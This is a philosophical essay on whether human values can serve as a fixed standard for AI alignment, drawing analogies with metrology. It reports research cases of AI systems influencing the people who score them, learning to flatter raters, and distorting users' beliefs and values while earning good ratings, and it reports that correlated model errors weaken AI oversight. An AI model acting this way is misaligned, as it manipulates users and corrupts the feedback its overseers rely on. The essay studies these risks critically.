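Anyone can report that human values have changed, just as anyone can report that the metre bar has shrunk. But they can say that the changed values are no longer the standard only if the standard is defined as the values people held at a particular date.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what each choice would reward. In their model, a system collects a score at every step, and its actions can change the person who does the scoring. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first dose at −100 and, once converted, each further dose at +100. Suppose that a step is a day and that a day without conspiracy theories scores 0. The totals for three days are:

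| Whose scores count | Conspiracy theories every day | None |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he is each day (undated) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start (dated) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

Only the dated definition protects Bob. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same definition would require the system to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovered. The definition can also lead a system to change the person it serves. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him in that life despite his misery.

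"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that every one either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One cautious definition allows an action only if every version of the person prefers the result to having no system at all. In the paper's example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, that means the system does nothing. The paper also points out that the scores can't settle whether an influence is good, since the same scores could describe piano lessons for a reluctant child, which many parents would approve of.

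In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) thinks people should judge a system by a target they fixed in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what the defendant could have known. If an AI system had invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2000, and transformers later did great harm, that harm wouldn't show that the system had been misaligned. This approach is more flexible than the standard of 1800 because each action has its own date. But Großmann also describes a *performative target shift*, in which a system's actions change the values by which people judge its later behaviour. This year's actions can therefore still influence next year's target, even when this year's target is fixed.

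### Something for values to match

A standard can be wrong when it is adopted only if there is something it was meant to match. For moral realists, who think that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, the obvious candidate is those truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares morality with mathematics, where it doesn't matter whether a human or an AI proves a theorem. If moral truths are like that, and an AI system is a genuine moral agent, it will depart from our list of values only where the list is wrong.

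Dai's reader could answer that AI should then follow the moral truth directly. This answer concedes that human values can be wrong. It also leaves a practical problem, because people can reach moral truth only through their own judgements. Values would become instruments for finding the truth, with errors like any other instrument. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that realists disagree about which moral claims are true, and that nobody has explained how to tell whether a list of values matches the facts or only our biases.

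People who reject realism can use idealised attitudes as the target, as Lewis and Yudkowsky did. They can also judge one part of human values by another. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that people say they want accurate and honest AI but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A system that learns from these ratings learns to flatter. We can call the ratings faulty without a theory of moral truth, because they conflict with what the same people say they want.

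### Situations that values never had to handle

Dai's worry about unfamiliar situations is mainly that human values are unfit for them, and it applies even if those values had no target and haven't changed. Spizzirri's example is consent. Developers train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before doing anything important. The assistant then becomes part of the user's life and builds up an emotional bond, and the user approves things he would never have approved without that bond. The rule hasn't changed, but it no longer protects the user's freedom to decide, which is why people wanted it.

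The reader who objected to Dai thought such cases show a lack of knowledge rather than a fault in anyone's values. He said he would be indifferent between two situations completely alien to him, and that learning more about them might settle the matter. Facts do settle some cases, but in Spizzirri's example two people could know everything about the user and the assistant and still disagree about whether the user's approval counts.

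Another reader argued that if people can never recognise the situations in which their values fail, nobody can solve the problem. If they can, the reader argued, their complete values already condemn those failures, and a system that understood people well would avoid them. The second half of this argument assumes that people's ability to recognise failures is always intact. But they often need time, accurate information and honest friends to do so, and an AI system could deprive them of all three. Some people also don't want to recognise such failures. Dai points out that someone who is sure of his values can tell his AI system to block any message that might change them.

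### Comparators and their errors

Metrologists corrected their standards with comparators whose errors were at least partly independent. For human values, the easiest comparator to get is people's judgements at other times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions spread over as long as two weeks, and six of the questions came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

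This resembles Regnault's test of thermometers. It shows that people's answers are inconsistent, but not which answer to trust. Some participants considered fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and ask whether AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. A person's judgements on different days also share any errors that came from their upbringing.

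Other people have different upbringings and get tired at different times, so their errors are more independent. AI could reduce that independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, warns that people who consult the same few models before deciding may all err in the same direction as the models. The same could happen with moral questions.

AI models themselves are a doubtful comparator, because developers train them on human text and human ratings. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested whether nine models from six families changed their judgements of fairness when only the gender or pronoun in a sentence changed. Some biases appeared in every family. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models showed more *omission bias* than people do, meaning that they judged harmful acts more harshly than equally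 harmful failures to act. (Some philosophers think that harmful acts really are worse, so even calling this a bias takes a side in ethics.)

Models also share errors with one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

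*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that number to five. The correlation may differ for moral questions. But it was higher among the most accurate judges, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

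Some evidence suggests that models don't simply copy human values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each company's larger models were further from the human answers than its smaller ones. But most models differed from the human answers in the same direction, much as the working standards at Sèvres all lost mass together. Where people and models do share an error, their agreement makes an independent dissenter look mistaken.

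Other cultures seem more promising, especially those that had little contact with one another. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis included moral sayings from around the world to illustrate how much cultures agree. He thought these cultures had all recognised an objective moral law. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses the book in an essay on AI and control, notes that the sayings illustrate the agreement but don't establish it. Even if the agreement is real, it might come from something else that all cultures share.

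### A shared cause

Evolution may give us a reason to doubt our values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the worry with a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave him a pill to make him believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. An *evolutionary debunking argument* applies the same reasoning to values, because natural selection shaped them by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally true.

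If this argument applies to all values, every human standard of comparison is suspect, and so are AI models that learned from human text. They could all agree and still be wrong, like kilogram cylinders that had lost the same amount of metal. Dale and Saad point out that even a plan to follow "the true moral theory", whatever it turns out to be, relies on a judgement about what AI ought to do, and the argument applies to that judgement too.

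Narrower debunking arguments leave room for correction. In one, people's bias toward their own species comes from old tribal tendencies, so they could correct it using values with a different origin. Knowing the mechanism helps to locate an error, as knowing about the tides helped astronomers trace one to the Earth's rotation, but it doesn't settle the question alone. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system that rejects values with tribal origins might also lose values that most people would want to keep, such as caring about friends and family.

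Evidence about evolution can count against a value even if right and wrong depend on human attitudes. That dependence might seem to avoid the problem, because evolution would then have created the standard instead of distorting it. Dale and Saad reply that evolution may also have influenced which theories of morality people find convincing. They also argue, more persuasively, from the view that what is right is what people would accept after reflecting with full information. That information includes where their values came from, and learning this might lead them to give some values up.

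Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments "extremely controversial" and don't claim that any particular one succeeds. They advise that AI systems should err towards changing their values too little in response, and that overseers should be able to correct them. A mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, but a justified one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

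They also propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which would act only when most or all of its members agreed. They hope that any one bad argument would mislead only some members. The simplest version uses three copies of the same model, GPT-4, with different moral views. This version looks weak given the later findings on shared errors, because the copies would have learned from the same text and ratings, and giving them different instructions might not remove the errors they share.

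### Revising values without a standard

Many recent writers accept that there is no agreed standard for revising values, and ask what people should do without one. Spizzirri argues that there is no neutral position from which to choose. If developers keep updating a system's values, the system itself keeps changing the target they are trying to match. If they add rules for settling conflicts between values, people will disagree about those rules too.

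One response is to agree on a fair procedure. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to deciding what is fair. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, is less troubled by this because he sees alignment as a matter of governance. He thinks people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, and that institutions should let the people it affects challenge the answer. Institutions can do this without first settling which values are correct, but they still have to decide whose challenges count.

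Kazeev and Phan object that a procedure among people with bad values may simply endorse those values. They want a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with checks that don't depend on approval. For example, forecasting scores can test accuracy, and patients' outcomes can test medical advice. These checks improve on ratings, but they test whether a system reaches a goal, not whether the goal is worth having. Kazeev and Phan accept this and leave the choice of goals to people, such as whether a school should aim at its pupils' earnings, their autonomy or civic harmony.

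*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises methods that treat people's present preferences as a permanent target. It cites Kanwal and Tran (2026), who describe alignment as regulating AI's influence on how preferences develop. Their approach addresses Dai's worry more directly than a better list of values would, but it still requires a way to tell good influence from bad, which Bob's scores couldn't provide.

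### Judges that a system can change

An AI system can change the people who judge it, and may score better as a result, whereas measuring a table doesn't change the metre bar. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with an AI assistant and found that users gave favourable ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were above average when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when the assistant seemed to have distorted their values or actions. The signs of distorted values or actions often included the user's regret, so the study may have missed people who were happy that their values had changed.

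Metrologists faced a milder version of this problem when their standard weights wore down with use, and they learned to detect the wear by keeping some standards in reserve. Researchers could similarly record people's judgements before a new system arrives, or compare heavy users with people who rarely use AI.

This reply helps only partly. Metal wears without any strategy, but developers may train an AI system on the same ratings that its influence improves. People who avoid AI still talk to people who use it, so it may influence them too. People's values should also change sometimes, so a difference between the two groups could mean that the heavy users had learned something.

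### Values as their own purpose

People wanted a stable kilogram for trade and science, and those needs didn't come from the metal cylinder that defined it. When metrologists replaced the cylinder, they could judge the new definition by those needs. But people would have to judge any replacement for their values by a purpose that is itself one of those values.

Lewis feared what would follow if one generation, the "conditioners", could decide the values of all later ones. Earlier teachers had passed on a morality that bound them too, but conditioners who didn't believe in an objective morality would have only their own desires to guide them. Carlsmith finds Lewis's argument sloppy in places but takes the comparison with AI seriously. Much discussion of alignment assumes that there is no objective morality, and alignment may give a small group of people lasting influence over the future's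 values.

The best reply is that people don't have to judge all their values at once. They can question one while relying on the others, as L'Arche's supporters did when they condemned its founder using convictions they had associated with him. Metrologists had no neutral starting point either, and they managed with Chang's method of using an imperfect standard to improve itself. This works as long as enough values stay stable to judge the rest. It would fail if AI changed many values at once, which is why the speed of change matters so much in Dai's argument.

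### Ethics without a theory of mass

The scientists who redefined the kilogram agreed about what mass is and how it relates to energy and frequency, so they could accept that a silicon sphere and a Kibble balance measure the same thing. Moral philosophers have no comparable shared theory. *Against Coercion*'s comparison with mathematics fails for a similar reason, since mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, but no one in ethics can check a moral argument that way. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai writes that many of the problems he has raised are philosophical. He thinks progress may depend on making AI systems good at philosophy, which he considers a neglected task.

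Regnault's work suggests a reply. He needed only one modest assumption, not a theory of heat, to expose bad thermometers. Ethics also has a few modest assumptions, for example, that a judgement is suspect if it rests on a false belief or changes with the wording of the question.

But it is less clear that every moral question has only one right answer. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality sometimes conflict, with no common measure to settle the conflict. In the hardest questions that Keswani and colleagues asked, four facts favoured one patient and four favoured the other. Someone who chose differently on different days may have made no mistake. By contrast, if two thermometers in the same oven disagree, at least one must be wrong, because the oven has only one temperature.

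### The size of a moral change

The kilogram as redefined in 2019 matched the old one to about one part in a hundred million, so hardly anyone had to change anything. Moral change has no unit to measure it in, and reformers often want a large change. Ending slavery, for example, would have been worthless if it had left everyone's situation almost unchanged.

Thermometry again offers a better comparison than the kilogram. When people came to trust thermoscopes over their own senses, they gave up the belief that caves are warmer in winter, but not the belief that fire is hotter than ice. Abolitionists likewise kept most of their society's morality, including its condemnation of theft and cruelty, and applied it to people others had excluded. So a proposed change can be continuous with existing values even when its consequences are enormous.

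This gives people something to look for, but no threshold. Counting the judgements a change preserves doesn't provide one, because the total depends on how people list them, and one judgement may matter more than a thousand others. Dale and Saad's advice to change too little also has a drawback, since a system that followed it in 1800 might have defended slavery for longer. Their safeguard is that overseers could correct the system later, but this would work only if the overseers could still recognise the mistake.
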